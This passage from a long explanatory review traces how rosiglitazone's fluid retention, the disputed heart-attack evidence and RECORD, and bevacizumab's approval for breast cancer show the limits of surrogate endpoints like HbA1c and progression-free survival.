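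### The same receptor in the kidney

PPAR-gamma is also present in the kidney, and patients on thiazolidinediones retain salt and water. About 5% of patients develop swelling, usually in the legs, as do about 18% of those who also take other diabetes drugs. Among patients on insulin, 16.2% of those who added 8 mg of rosiglitazone had swelling, compared with 4.7% of those on insulin alone. The retained fluid increases blood volume, so the heart has to work harder. A heart that is already weak may not keep up, and fluid then collects in the lungs and legs.

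In *Thiazolidinediones expand body fluid volume through PPARγ stimulation*, Guan, Hao and colleagues showed that these drugs cause fluid retention in mice by acting on PPAR-gamma. Treated mice quickly gained weight from extra body water, but not when the researchers had deleted the PPAR-gamma gene in only the collecting duct, the last stretch of the kidney's tubules. Fluid retention is therefore an on-target side effect, unlike the rise in blood pressure from torcetrapib, which occurred even in rats that have no CETP, that drug's target.

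Researchers still disagree about where in the kidney the drugs cause fluid retention. Guan and colleagues thought the drugs increased the activity of the epithelial sodium channel, a pore in the collecting duct that lets sodium back into the body. Amiloride, which blocks this channel, also prevented the weight gain. But when other researchers disabled the channel in the collecting ducts of mice, the mice retained almost as much fluid as normal ones. In several standard lines of kidney cells, the drugs did not increase sodium flow through the channel either.

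The two results may fit together if the important channels are slightly further upstream, in the connecting tubule. *PPARγ Agonist-Induced Fluid Retention Depends on αENaC Expression in Connecting Tubules* tested mice with the channel disabled in both places. Ten days of rosiglitazone raised total body water by 8.4% in normal mice but only 1.3% in the altered mice.

Horita and colleagues favour the proximal tubule, the first part of the kidney tubule, as another site of salt retention. It reabsorbs about 70% of the sodium that enters the tubules, compared with about 3% in the collecting duct, according to *Anti-Diabetic Therapy and Heart Failure*, so a small proportional change there could have a large effect. Horita's group found that thiazolidinediones strongly stimulated sodium transport in proximal tubules from rabbits, rats and humans, but not from mice. If that is right, the experiments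 on genetically altered mice could not have detected this route, and human patients may retain salt in more than one place.

*Renal and Vascular Mechanisms of Thiazolidinedione-Induced Fluid Retention* describes a trial in 381 patients with diabetes that compared three diuretics for treating the fluid retention that rosiglitazone causes. Spironolactone, which makes the sodium channel less active, and hydrochlorothiazide, which acts upstream of the collecting duct, both worked well. Furosemide, the usual treatment for swelling, did little. The trial supports the idea that rosiglitazone causes fluid retention by acting late in the kidney tubule, but it doesn't establish exactly where.

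*Research progress on the pathophysiological mechanisms of pioglitazone-induced heart failure* (Li, Zhang and Li, 2026) treats the collecting duct as the settled location of the effect, which goes further than the evidence. The disagreement is about location rather than the receptor, because the effect in the proximal tubule also depends on the drug binding to PPAR-gamma.

Thiazolidinediones may also damage heart muscle directly. Li and colleagues rate the evidence for this as limited because most of it comes from cultured cells. They cite an experiment on isolated rat hearts in which rosiglitazone and pioglitazone, the other thiazolidinedione in common use, caused oxidative stress without involving PPAR-gamma. That would be an off-target effect, but nobody has shown that it contributes to heart failure in patients.

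### Bone and LDL cholesterol

Cells in the bone marrow can become either fat cells or cells that build bone. Activating PPAR-gamma pushes them towards fat, which is the usual explanation for the fractures that rosiglitazone causes. In RECORD, a trial of more than five years, 185 patients on rosiglitazone had fractures, compared with 118 on other drugs, according to Healio (2009). Most of the increase was among women, and in the arms, lower legs and feet. The American College of Cardiology's *Rosiglitazone Evaluated for Cardiovascular Outcomes in Oral Agent Combination Therapy* (2010) mentions that pioglitazone, which also activates PPAR-gamma, caused more fractures in the PERISCOPE trial. This shared side effect is further evidence that activating the receptor causes the fractures.

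Rosiglitazone also raises LDL cholesterol, by an average of 18.6% compared with placebo after 26 weeks at the highest dose, according to its label. For a patient who starts at 120 mg/dL, that is a rise of about 22 mg/dL. By the rule from trials of LDL-lowering drugs, a rise of that size would cause about 8% more heart attacks and strokes in the first year and 17% more in later years.

It is less certain that the rise in LDL cholesterol comes from PPAR-gamma alone, since pioglitazone has better effects on blood fats. Nissen and Wolski point out that even closely related drugs that activate this receptor switch different sets of genes on and off. A side effect can therefore come from the intended receptor and still occur with only one drug.

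### The 2007 analysis of heart attacks

The FDA had warned about heart failure in 2001 and 2006. In May 2007 Nissen, the cardiologist who had led the ILLUSTRATE trial of torcetrapib, and his colleague Kathy Wolski raised the possibility that rosiglitazone also caused heart attacks. They combined the results of 42 trials, each lasting more than 24 weeks, in which 15,560 patients took rosiglitazone and 12,283 took other drugs or placebo. Many of these results came from GSK's public register of its trials and had never appeared in a journal.

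There were 86 heart attacks in the rosiglitazone groups and 72 in the control groups. Nissen and Wolski compared the groups within each trial and then combined the comparisons. The odds ratio was 1.43 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98) for heart attack and 1.64 (0.98 to 2.74) for cardiovascular death. Dividing total heart attacks by total patients would have made the drug look slightly protective, with rates of 0.55% on rosiglitazone and 0.59% in the control groups, because some trials had far more patients in one group than in the other. In ADOPT, for example, which followed patients for years instead of months, 2,895 of the 4,351 patients were in the control groups, so a large share of the control patients had a long time to have a heart attack.

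The lower end of the confidence interval for heart attacks was barely above 1, and Nissen and Wolski acknowledged that reclassifying a few events could change the result. Most of the trials were not designed to study heart disease, and most had no committee to confirm reported heart attacks. Nissen and Wolski did not have records for individual patients, so they could not account for when events happened. They also thought the risk had appeared too quickly, and was too large, for the rise in LDL cholesterol to explain it fully.

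*Thiazolidinediones* describes another meta-analysis from 2007, of four trials with 14,291 participants, which found a similar relative risk of 1.42 for heart attack. The relative risk of heart failure was 2.09, but cardiovascular deaths were no more frequent. The two analyses drew on some of the same trials, so they do not independently confirm each other.

Other statisticians got different answers from the same data by treating trials with few events differently. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* reports that with some arguably better methods, the increase in heart attacks was no longer statistically significant. Events were also scarce in a later set of 54 rosiglitazone trials, which *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* uses as an example. Nobody had a major cardiovascular event in 15 of those trials, and in another 21 trials only one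 group had any.

In about two-thirds of those 54 trials, control patients dropped out at a higher rate than rosiglitazone patients. If investigators stopped recording events once a patient left, they followed the rosiglitazone patients for longer and would have counted more heart attacks among them even if the drug were harmless. Nissen and Wolski had used odds ratios, assuming that follow-up was similar in all groups.

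### RECORD and the dispute over its conduct

A large trial designed to measure cardiovascular outcomes was already running. European regulators had asked for it when they approved rosiglitazone in 2000. The investigators enrolled 4,447 patients whose diabetes was poorly controlled on one of two older drugs, metformin or a sulfonylurea. They randomly assigned 2,220 to add rosiglitazone and 2,227 to take the two older drugs together, and followed them for an average of five and a half years (Home, Pocock and colleagues, 2009, *Rosiglitazone evaluated for cardiovascular outcomes in oral agent combination therapy*).

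The main outcome was a hospital stay or death from cardiovascular causes. This happened to 321 patients on rosiglitazone and 323 in the control group, for a hazard ratio of 0.99 (0.85 to 1.16). The investigators had decided in advance that rosiglitazone would count as no worse than the other drugs if the upper end of that interval stayed below 1.20, and it did.

Heart failure led to hospital admission or death in 61 patients on rosiglitazone and 29 in the control group. The hazard ratio was 2.10 (1.35 to 3.27), and there was about one extra case for every 70 patients on rosiglitazone over the trial. All of these patients also counted towards the main outcome. Subtracting them leaves 260 patients on rosiglitazone and 294 in the control group who had only other cardiovascular events. The totals for the main outcome were therefore nearly equal because the extra heart failure cases on rosiglitazone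 were offset by fewer patients with only other events. That smaller number could be due to chance, a real benefit or the way the trial was run.

RECORD was open-label, meaning patients and doctors knew who was taking which drug. A doctor's opinion of rosiglitazone could influence whether he or she admitted a patient with chest pain or sent the case to the committee that judged events. The committee did not know which drug the patient was taking, but it could only judge the cases it received.

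For heart attacks alone, the hazard ratio was 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63). The confidence interval includes both the 43% increase that Nissen and Wolski had found and a 20% reduction. RECORD therefore could not have settled whether rosiglitazone raises the risk of heart attack, even if it had been conducted faultlessly.

After a divided expert panel considered the drug in July 2010, the FDA required GSK to commission a second review of all deaths, heart attacks and strokes in RECORD, which the Duke Clinical Research Institute carried out. Mahaffey (2013) explains that its reviewers were to receive all the raw data on participants and judge events by both the original definitions and newer ones. They did not know which drug each patient had taken. According to BioCentury's *Re-adjudication replays RECORD results*, they found that 6.3% of patients on rosiglitazone and 7.2% of the others had died, and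 their results for cardiovascular events agreed with the original ones.

FDA staff disagreed about how much this proved. Thomas Marciniak, a senior reviewer, accused the original investigators of deleting, reinterpreting or withholding outcomes that looked bad for the drug. He argued that Duke's second review could not correct this because it relied on data from the same investigators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Avandia review by FDA examines whether dangers were overdrawn* (2013). His colleague Karen Mahoney saw no sign of fraudulent intent. Another reviewer, Preston Dunnmon, called the second review "well conceived, well executed, and comprehensive", according to MDedge's *FDA panel starts review of rosiglitazone CV data*.

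Duke's work makes it unlikely that misjudged cases hid a large increase in deaths, but it cannot rule out that some heart attacks were never recorded. According to Journal Watch (2013), all sides accepted that an open-label trial could never give definitive assurance about the drug's safety.

The heart failure result is harder to dismiss. Investigators who favoured rosiglitazone would have recorded too few cases on the drug, but they recorded twice as many as in the comparison group. Doctors who had read the warnings may have looked harder for heart failure in patients taking rosiglitazone, but other trials found the same increase, and the drug's effect on the kidney explains it.

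### Records of individual patients

Wallach and colleagues obtained better data after GSK began to share its trial records with outside researchers. They had patient-level data from 33 trials with 21,156 people, 11,837 of them on rosiglitazone. They counted how many patients had a heart attack, had heart failure or died of any cause. The odds ratio for this combined outcome was 1.33 (1.09 to 1.61), and heart failure probably accounts for much of the increase.

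They then added summary results for heart attacks from 103 further trials with 23,683 patients. Their main estimates appear below with the earlier ones.

| | Heart attack | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nissen and Wolski, 42 trials | 1.43 (1.03–1.98) | Not analysed |
| RECORD | 1.14 (0.80–1.63) | 2.10 (1.35–3.27) |
| Wallach and colleagues, 33 trials with patient-level data | 1.17 (0.92–1.51) | 1.54 (1.14–2.09) |
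| Wallach and colleagues, with summary data from 103 more trials | 1.09 (0.88–1.35) | Not analysed |

RECORD's figures are hazard ratios and the others are odds ratios, but the two are close when events are this rare. Wallach and colleagues repeated the heart attack analysis with different statistical methods and combinations of trials. The estimates ranged from 1.07 to 1.30, but few were far enough above 1 to rule out chance. The highest came from analysing the patient-level data with Nissen and Wolski's method. Every method showed a clear increase in heart failure, and adding RECORD raised the main estimate to 1.75.

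Wallach and colleagues could compare the original records with GSK's summaries for 29 trials. In 26 of these, the records contained more heart attacks than the summaries. In five trials, the records contained fewer cardiovascular deaths than the summaries. The errors in the summaries did not all favour the drug, but they were common enough to matter when the dispute concerned a few dozen events.

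Wallach and colleagues judged that 30 of the 34 trials with patient-level data, counting RECORD, had a high or unclear risk of bias from missing outcomes. The additional trials contributed little because most were short and together they included only 83 heart attacks.

The evidence suggests that rosiglitazone causes heart failure and may modestly increase heart attacks. The rise in LDL cholesterol would produce an increase in heart attacks of roughly 9% in the first year, which trials like these could not distinguish from no effect.

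### Pioglitazone

Pioglitazone activates the same receptor as rosiglitazone, so comparing the two drugs shows which effects they share. In the PROactive trial, investigators randomly assigned 5,238 patients with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of cardiovascular disease to pioglitazone or placebo. The hazard ratio was 0.90 for the main outcome, a broad mixture of events in the heart, brain and legs, but this difference could be due to chance. The ratio for heart attack, stroke or death from any cause was 0.84, and chance was a less likely explanation (P = 0.027). Among patients who had already had a heart attack, pioglitazone reduced further heart attacks by 28%.

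These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because the trial missed its main target and the better figures come from a secondary outcome and a subgroup. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that activating PPAR-gamma causes heart attacks. However, about 6% of patients on pioglitazone were hospitalized with heart failure, compared with 4% on placebo, and Li and colleagues report that this risk rises with the dose.

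Rosiglitazone and pioglitazone both cause fluid retention, heart failure and fractures, as expected if these effects come from the shared receptor. If rosiglitazone also causes heart attacks, it must do so through an effect that pioglitazone lacks or offsets, and the obvious candidate is its worse effect on blood fats. Wallach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 16 observational studies in which patients on rosiglitazone had more heart attacks, heart failure and deaths than patients on pioglitazone. But doctors chose which drug each patient took, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

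A third drug, muraglitazar, activated both PPAR-gamma and a related receptor, PPAR-alpha. It also lowered blood sugar, but patients taking it had more cardiovascular events, and its manufacturer abandoned it. So knowing that a drug lowers HbA1c through PPAR-gamma was not enough to predict whether it would raise or lower the risk of heart attacks.

Chemists have tried to separate the receptor's good effects from its bad ones. Rivoglitazone never reached the market because it behaved much like pioglitazone. Li and colleagues describe a more selective compound that stops cells from attaching acetyl groups to PPAR-gamma. It improved insulin sensitivity in diabetic mice without weight gain, fluid retention or an enlarged heart. If it does the same in people, the on-target risk would come from the way existing drugs activate the receptor, and other ways of acting on it could avoid that risk.

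### Whether lower blood sugar prevents heart attacks

Rosiglitazone's side effects do not show whether HbA1c is a bad surrogate. In his talk for the Institute of Medicine, Fleming asked whether a fall in HbA1c of half a percentage point over six months could predict fewer long-term complications. The answer depends on the complication. High blood sugar damages small vessels in the eyes, kidneys and nerves, which can lead to blindness, kidney failure and loss of feeling. People with diabetes also have more disease in the large arteries, which causes heart attacks and strokes, but high blood pressure, LDL cholesterol and smoking also contribute to it.

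Some trials have tested blood sugar control by randomly assigning patients to a target instead of a drug. The UK Prospective Diabetes Study enrolled 3,867 people with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes and followed them for about ten years. Intensive treatment with a sulfonylurea or insulin brought average HbA1c down to 7.0%, compared with 7.9% under ordinary treatment. Small-vessel complications fell by 25% and heart attacks by 16%, though the fall in heart attacks narrowly missed statistical significance.

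The evidence for small vessels also relies partly on intermediate measures. Much of the 25% reduction was in laser treatment for damaged retinas, which is closer than HbA1c to what patients care about but is not the same as blindness.

ACCORD tested a more ambitious target in 10,251 patients with diabetes for about ten years and a high risk of heart disease. The investigators aimed for an HbA1c below 6.0% with intensive treatment and between 7.0% and 7.9% with standard treatment, and reached 6.4% and 7.5%. They stopped the intensive treatment after three and a half years because 257 patients in that group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group (hazard ratio 1.22, 1.01 to 1.46). Yet non-fatal heart attacks were 24% less frequent under intensive treatment.

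The investigators could not explain the deaths. Patients on intensive treatment had about three times as many episodes of severe low blood sugar, and many gained a lot of weight. Rosiglitazone was also a possible cause, because 91% of the intensive group took it at some point, compared with 58% of the other group. The investigators found no link between the drug and the deaths, but they had not randomly assigned patients to rosiglitazone, so this is only weak evidence that the drug wasn't responsible. ACCORD shows that a particular way of reaching a very low HbA1c was harmful, but not that the low HbA1c caused the deaths.

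In another trial of 11,140 patients, ADVANCE, intensive treatment lowered HbA1c to 6.5%, compared with 7.3% under standard treatment, without increasing deaths. It reduced small-vessel complications by 14%, mostly through less kidney disease, and had no clear effect on large-vessel complications. *Intensive glucose control and macrovascular outcomes in type 2 diabetes* (Turnbull et al., 2009) pooled these three trials with a smaller one in American veterans, about 27,000 patients in all. Lowering HbA1c by an average of 0.9 percentage points reduced heart attacks by 15% (6% to 24%). It did not reduce deaths (hazard ratio 1.04, 0.90 to 1.20) or heart failure (hazard ratio 1.00, 0.86 to 1.16).

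HbA1c therefore differs from HDL cholesterol. Lowering HbA1c protects small vessels and probably prevents some heart attacks, though slowly. In the British trial, the reduction in heart attacks became statistically significant after another ten years of follow-up, even though the difference in HbA1c had disappeared soon after the trial ended. Most rosiglitazone trials lasted about six months, which was long enough for the drug to cause fluid retention but too short for lower blood sugar to benefit the heart much.

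Rosiglitazone fits Fleming's diagram D, in which a drug improves a surrogate that matters but harms the patient by another route. Its effect on heart failure is also an example of the surrogate paradox in the looser sense, because people with higher HbA1c have more heart failure, yet rosiglitazone lowered HbA1c and caused heart failure. The paradox is not established for death, because neither RECORD nor the pooled trials showed a clear increase in deaths.

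### Restriction, suspension and the 2008 guidance

Regulators in Europe and the United States had much the same evidence and reached different decisions. In July 2007, an FDA advisory committee voted 20 to 3 that rosiglitazone increased the risk of heart problems caused by poor blood supply. The FDA strengthened the drug's warnings but kept it on sale. At a second meeting, in July 2010, 12 of the 33 panel members voted to withdraw it, according to Pink Sheet's *Avandia RECORD Study Re-Analysis To Get FDA Committee Scrutiny*.

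European regulators suspended the drug that year. The FDA let it stay on sale but soon made it available only through special mail-order pharmacies.

The FDA began to lift these limits in 2013, after Duke's review of RECORD, but few doctors went back to prescribing the drug. Wallach and colleagues note that by then the drug had left the market in most countries and its US use had fallen sharply since the 2007 warnings.

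The episode changed what the FDA required of other diabetes drugs. From December 2008, a company had to show before approval that its drug was unlikely to raise the rate of major cardiovascular events by 80% or more, which meant that the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8. If the limit was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company might have to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3.

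These limits determine how large the trials must be. By the standard formula, a trial of a drug with no effect needs about 122 patients with events to have a 90% chance of excluding a ratio of 1.8, and about 611 to exclude 1.3. Nissen and Wolski's meta-analysis included 158 heart attacks across 42 trials.

Rosiglitazone might still have met the guidance's limits. The outcome usually measured under the guidance combined heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death, but left out heart failure, the harm for which the evidence was strongest. In RECORD, the hazard ratio for that combined outcome was 0.93 (0.74 to 1.15), with the upper bound below both limits.

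In March 2020 the FDA withdrew the guidance and proposed a replacement without the fixed limits. The new draft asked companies for longer studies in more varied patients, including older people and people with heart or kidney disease. By then the required trials had found no drug that increased heart attacks the way rosiglitazone was thought to, but some drugs had raised the risk of heart failure and others had lowered it. Saxagliptin, which prolongs the action of a gut hormone that stimulates insulin, did not change the rate of major cardiovascular events but raised hospital stays for heart failure by 27%.

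### SGLT2 inhibitors and heart failure

The SGLT2 inhibitors brought the more welcome surprise. They block a protein in the kidney's proximal tubule that returns glucose and sodium to the blood together. Patients then lose glucose and some salt and water in their urine, and their HbA1c falls. The effect on fluid is roughly the opposite of rosiglitazone's.

AJMC's *Deeper dive into rosiglitazone data reveals link to CV risk* recounts that companies ran the required trials solely to show that their drugs did no harm. In 2015, one of these trials, in 7,020 patients with type 2 diabetes and cardiovascular disease, found that empagliflozin reduced hospital stays for heart failure by 35%. Lower blood sugar cannot explain this, because empagliflozin lowered HbA1c by about half a percentage point, and the trials of lower blood sugar targets had lowered it by more without any effect on heart failure.

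The DAPA-HF trial confirmed that the benefit does not depend on HbA1c. In it, 4,744 patients who already had heart failure, more than half of them without diabetes, took dapagliflozin or placebo. Over about 18 months, 16.3% of those on dapagliflozin died of cardiovascular causes or had worsening heart failure, compared with 21.2% of those on placebo. The benefit was about as large in patients without diabetes as in those with it.

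Researchers still debate how SGLT2 inhibitors protect the heart, and fluid loss may be only part of the explanation. Li and colleagues report that an SGLT2 inhibitor reduced fluid build-up in mice on pioglitazone, and that patients taking both types of drug have less heart failure than those on pioglitazone alone, though the evidence in patients is mostly observational. Rosiglitazone and empagliflozin would have ranked about the same by HbA1c, even though empagliflozin reduced heart failure by a third and rosiglitazone doubled it in RECORD.

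## Bevacizumab in breast cancer: slower progression without longer survival

Torcetrapib and rosiglitazone harmed patients in ways that their surrogate measures could not detect. Bevacizumab, which Genentech sells as Avastin, also caused some serious harm, but the main puzzle in breast cancer is that it delayed tumour growth, yet no trial showed that the women who took it lived longer. The FDA approved it for breast cancer in 2008 because of that delay and revoked the approval in 2011.

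The patients had metastatic cancer, which has spread from the breast to other parts of the body. Richard Pazdur, who ran the FDA's cancer drug office, described the disease as essentially incurable, with a median survival of 18 to 24 months (Pazdur (2010), in *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication*). Treatment aims to relieve symptoms and lengthen life without reducing its quality.

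### How bevacizumab works

A solid tumour needs its own blood supply to grow beyond about two millimetres. *Blocking Tumoral Angiogenesis VEGF/VEGFR Pathway* (Chitoran, Rotaru and colleagues, 2025) explains how it gets one. As the tumour outgrows the nearest vessels, its cells run short of oxygen and release a protein called vascular endothelial growth factor (VEGF). VEGF attaches to receptors on the cells lining nearby blood vessels, and the vessels sprout new branches. These branches are leaky and collapse easily, so the tumour remains short of oxygen and keeps releasing VEGF.

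In 1971 the surgeon Judah Folkman suggested treating cancer by cutting off the tumour's blood supply. Bevacizumab is an antibody that binds to VEGF and stops it from reaching its receptors. Immature vessels in the tumour then wither and fewer new ones form. The remaining vessels become more normal, which may help chemotherapy reach the cancer cells, so doctors usually give bevacizumab with chemotherapy.

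### How doctors judge progression

Progression-free survival (PFS) ends when the cancer grows or the patient dies. In the main breast cancer trials, about 80% of progression events came from measuring tumours, mostly on scans. By the usual criteria, a cancer has progressed if the combined diameter of the measured tumours is at least 20% above its lowest point or a new tumour appears, whether or not the patient feels any different.

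Measuring progression depends on judgement, because someone chooses which tumours to measure and decides where their edges are. It also depends on the schedule, because doctors discover growth only at the next scan. If scans are nine weeks apart, many patients will appear to progress in the same week, and a few patients can determine whether the median stays the same or jumps by two months. The date of death doesn't depend on judgement or the scan schedule, but deaths take much longer to observe.

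### E2100 and the approval

In the E2100 trial, 722 women who had not yet had chemotherapy for metastatic disease took paclitaxel, a standard chemotherapy drug, with or without bevacizumab. Their tumours did not have high levels of HER2, the protein that the drug trastuzumab targets. Bevacizumab lengthened median progression-free survival by 5.5 months, with a hazard ratio of 0.48 (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.61). Tumours shrank substantially in 48.9% of patients on the combination and 22.2% of those on paclitaxel alone. The hazard ratio for overall survival was 0.87 (0.72 to 1.05), so the trial did not establish that the drug lengthened life.

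An FDA advisory committee voted 5 to 4 against approval in December 2007. Some members considered a 5.5-month delay in progression a benefit in itself. Others doubted that it meant much without longer survival or fewer symptoms. The FDA sided with the minority and granted accelerated approval in February 2008. The agency was also somewhat reassured by the survival result, which made it unlikely that the drug was shortening lives.

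*FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval* (Karst, 2011) dates accelerated approval to 1992. A company that receives it must complete further trials to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if those trials fail. Genentech offered two trials that had already begun, AVADO and RIBBON-1. Their main outcome was also PFS, so they could show whether E2100's effect on PFS was repeatable, but they were poorly suited to showing whether PFS predicted longer survival.

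The table's PFS figures come from Pazdur, and its median survival times come from *The Impact of Bevacizumab (Avastin) on Survival in Metastatic Solid Tumors* by Amit, Ben-Aharon and colleagues (2013). The AVADO figures are for the higher of two doses.

| Trial and chemotherapy | PFS hazard ratio | Gain in median PFS | Median survival without and with bevacizumab |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2100, paclitaxel | 0.48 | 5.5 months | 25.2 and 26.7 months |
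| AVADO, docetaxel | 0.62 | 0.9 months | 31.9 and 30.2 months |
| RIBBON-1, taxane or anthracycline | 0.64 | 1.2 months | 23.8 and 25.2 months |
| RIBBON-1, capecitabine | 0.69 | 2.9 months | 21 and 29 months |

None of the survival differences was statistically significant, not even the eight-month gain in the last row. Median survival times are imprecise in groups of a few hundred patients, so neither that gain nor the small loss in AVADO is strong evidence of a real effect.

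AVADO and RIBBON-1 had similar hazard ratios for PFS but different gains in median PFS. If patients in AVADO had progressed at a constant rate, a hazard ratio of 0.62 would have added about five months to the control median of 8.2 months. Pazdur reports a gain of 0.9 months, and Amit and colleagues list 1.9 months for the same comparison. The drug may have helped mainly patients who progressed later than the median, or the timing of scans may have distorted the medians. In either case, the gain in median PFS is an unreliable measure of how well the drug worked.

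### Whether E2100 exaggerated the effect

The E2100 investigators planned to wait until 546 patients had progressed or died, but stopped the trial at an interim analysis, after 357 had. Investigators stop a trial early for benefit when the results look unusually good, and such results are often partly due to chance. Pazdur suggested that E2100's result was a "random high" and that the smaller effects in the later trials were closer to the truth.

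Early stopping probably does not explain the whole difference. The remaining 189 events would have had to show no benefit for E2100's hazard ratio to rise from 0.48 to AVADO's 0.62. E2100's confidence interval also excludes all three later hazard ratios, though it only narrowly excludes AVADO's.

The design of E2100 may have contributed, because doctors and patients knew who was taking bevacizumab, and this could have influenced how they judged doubtful cases of progression. AVADO and RIBBON-1 used a placebo.

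Another possibility is that bevacizumab works better with paclitaxel. Amit and colleagues mention a hypothesis that frequent doses of paclitaxel also hinder blood vessel growth. Pazdur replied that neither clinical nor laboratory evidence supported a special interaction, and that Genentech itself had proposed the two later trials on the assumption that the choice of chemotherapy would not matter. *Effect of Angiogenesis Inhibitor Bevacizumab on Survival in Patients with Cancer* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2012) compared results across cancers and found similar effects with different classes of chemotherapy, but it did not analyze paclitaxel separately.

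If E2100 overstated the effect on PFS, that would explain why later trials found a smaller one. It would also make the lack of a survival gain less surprising, because a drug that delays progression by one to three months may not lengthen life by more than that.

### Long survival after progression

A patient's survival is the time until progression plus the time she lives afterwards. Broglio and Berry used this sum in 2009 to calculate how often a trial would detect a survival gain from a drug that delays progression. Amit and colleagues report that Broglio and Berry found a more than 90% chance of detecting a statistically significant gain if patients live for two months after progression, but a less than 20% chance if they live for 24 months.

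Suppose progression takes an average of 6 months without a drug and 9 months with it, and the drug has no effect after progression. Average survival rises by 3 months whether patients live for an average of 2 months after progression or 24. But survival varies much more from patient to patient when the average is 24, which makes the gain harder to detect. The table shows how many patients a trial would need to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The calculation assumes that progression and death occur at constant rates, that time to progression and survival after it are independent, and that the trial follows every patient until death.

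| Gain in average PFS | Average survival after progression | Average survival without and with the drug | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 months | 8 and 11 months | 110 |
| 3 months | 24 months | 30 and 33 months | 1,100 |
| 1.2 months | 24 months | 30 and 31.2 months | 6,750 |

E2100 had about 360 patients in each group. A trial of that size would have about a 36% chance of detecting the gain under the assumptions in the second row, and about a 10% chance under those in the third row.

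Breast cancer is near the long end of this range. In E2100's control group, median survival exceeded median PFS by about 19 months. If bevacizumab had lengthened median survival by the full 5.5 months that it delayed progression, the median would have risen from 25.2 to about 30.7 months. This corresponds to a hazard ratio of roughly 0.82, well inside the trial's confidence interval of 0.72 to 1.05. E2100 is therefore compatible with bevacizumab lengthening life by as much as it delayed progression, and also with it not lengthening life at all.

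This argument is the best defence of bevacizumab's record, but it only explains why a survival gain might have gone undetected. It assumes that time gained before progression is not lost afterwards, which is the point in dispute. Pazdur also noted that trastuzumab in 1998 and gemcitabine in 2004 had lengthened both PFS and overall survival as first treatments for metastatic breast cancer. Trials can therefore detect a survival gain if the drug is effective enough, although long survival after progression makes this harder.

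The FDA had recommended overall survival as the endpoint for trials of such treatments since 1999. It had not agreed to progression-free survival (PFS) as an endpoint in E2100, AVADO or RIBBON-1 before those trials began.

### Later use of bevacizumab by control patients

Survival comparisons are harder to interpret when control patients take the experimental drug after their cancer progresses, a practice called crossover. Crossover doesn't affect PFS, which has already ended by then. But if the drug also works when taken later, the control patients may live as long as those who took it from the start. The survival comparison is then between early and late use of the drug, rather than between use and no use.

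Crossover could hide a survival benefit only if bevacizumab lengthened life when patients took it later. Trials in women who had already had chemotherapy give little evidence that it does. In AVF2119g, which had 462 patients, adding bevacizumab to capecitabine did not significantly affect PFS or survival. In RIBBON-2, which had 684, the drug lengthened median PFS by 2.1 months but did not significantly change survival (a median of 18.6 months with it and 17.8 without). These trials could have missed a small gain for the reason Broglio and Berry gave, so crossover may have hidden a small benefit, but it is unlikely to have hidden a large one.

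Statisticians can try to remove the effect of crossover. One way is to estimate how much the drug extends a patient's remaining life, then subtract that extra time from the survival of control patients who switched. This usually assumes that the drug multiplies remaining survival time by the same factor whenever a patient starts it. Another way is to stop counting patients when they switch and give more weight to similar patients who did not, which works only if the investigators recorded everything that influenced both the decision to switch and survival.

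The American Association for Cancer Research considers these methods validated and wants trials to keep offering crossover, partly because it encourages patients to enrol (AACR (2025)). The FDA instead recommends limiting crossover mainly to diseases with few or no other treatments, and counting all deaths in the primary analysis regardless of what treatment patients took later. It warns that many of the adjustments rest on assumptions that nobody can verify.

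### Damage to healthy blood vessels

Healthy tissue also needs VEGF, which helps keep blood vessels relaxed, maintain the kidney's filters and heal wounds. Patients on bevacizumab often develop high blood pressure and leak protein into their urine. More rarely, they have bleeding, a hole in the bowel, a stroke or a heart attack. These side effects are on-target, meaning they come from blocking VEGF itself.

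Amit and colleagues pooled trials in many cancers and found that patients on bevacizumab had about five times the risk of high blood pressure and seven times the risk of protein in the urine. Fatal side effects were also more frequent, with a risk ratio of 1.48 (1.11 to 1.98), or about one extra death for every 117 patients. Lung cancer accounts for some of this increase, since lung tumours can bleed into the airways. Pazdur attributed the deaths of 0.8% to 1.2% of patients in the breast cancer trials to the drug.

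These deaths matter to a patient deciding whether to take bevacizumab, but they are too few to have cancelled out a large survival benefit. If 1% of patients die of side effects and each would otherwise have lived another 25 months, average survival falls by a quarter of a month. That is about 5% of a 5.5-month gain and about 20% of a 1.2-month gain. The estimate omits patients who survived a stroke or heart attack but died sooner because of it, so the actual loss was probably somewhat larger.

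### Whether tumours adapt and spread

Almost every cancer eventually starts growing again during treatment that blocks VEGF. If the drug also changes the tumour so that it grows or spreads faster from then on, patients could lose the time they had gained before progression.

Two mouse studies raised this concern in 2009. Ebos and colleagues gave mice a short course of sunitinib, which blocks VEGF's receptors and several others. Cancer cells then spread faster, and the mice died sooner. Pàez-Ribes and colleagues blocked VEGF signalling in mice and found that tumours became more invasive and in some cases spread more.

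In *Chronic exposure of colorectal cancer cells to bevacizumab promotes compensatory pathways*, Fan, Samuel and colleagues (2011) grew human bowel cancer cells with bevacizumab for three months. The adapted cells multiplied no faster than ordinary ones, but they were two to three times as mobile and produced more VEGF and related proteins. A drug that blocks VEGF receptors reduced their movement, so the cells seem to have compensated for bevacizumab by strengthening VEGF signalling. Tumours spread in 10 of 12 mice injected with adapted cells and 4 of 11 injected with ordinary ones.

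These experiments show that rebound can happen, but their conditions differed from those of the patients. Fan and colleagues point out that the earlier mouse studies used drugs against VEGF signalling without chemotherapy, while nearly all patients receive both. In their own study, the cancer cells adapted in a dish, away from the blood vessels that bevacizumab mainly affects. Those cells also came from bowel cancer, in which bevacizumab has lengthened patients' lives. If this kind of adaptation were enough to erase a survival gain, it should have erased the gain in bowel cancer too.

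In 2011, Miles and colleagues looked for rebound in patients by pooling five placebo-controlled trials with 4,205 participants. They compared patients who had stopped bevacizumab with patients who had stopped placebo, and found no sign that the disease sped up. Patients did not stop at random, so the two groups may have differed by then. But a strong rebound like that seen in some of the mice should still have been visible among so many people.

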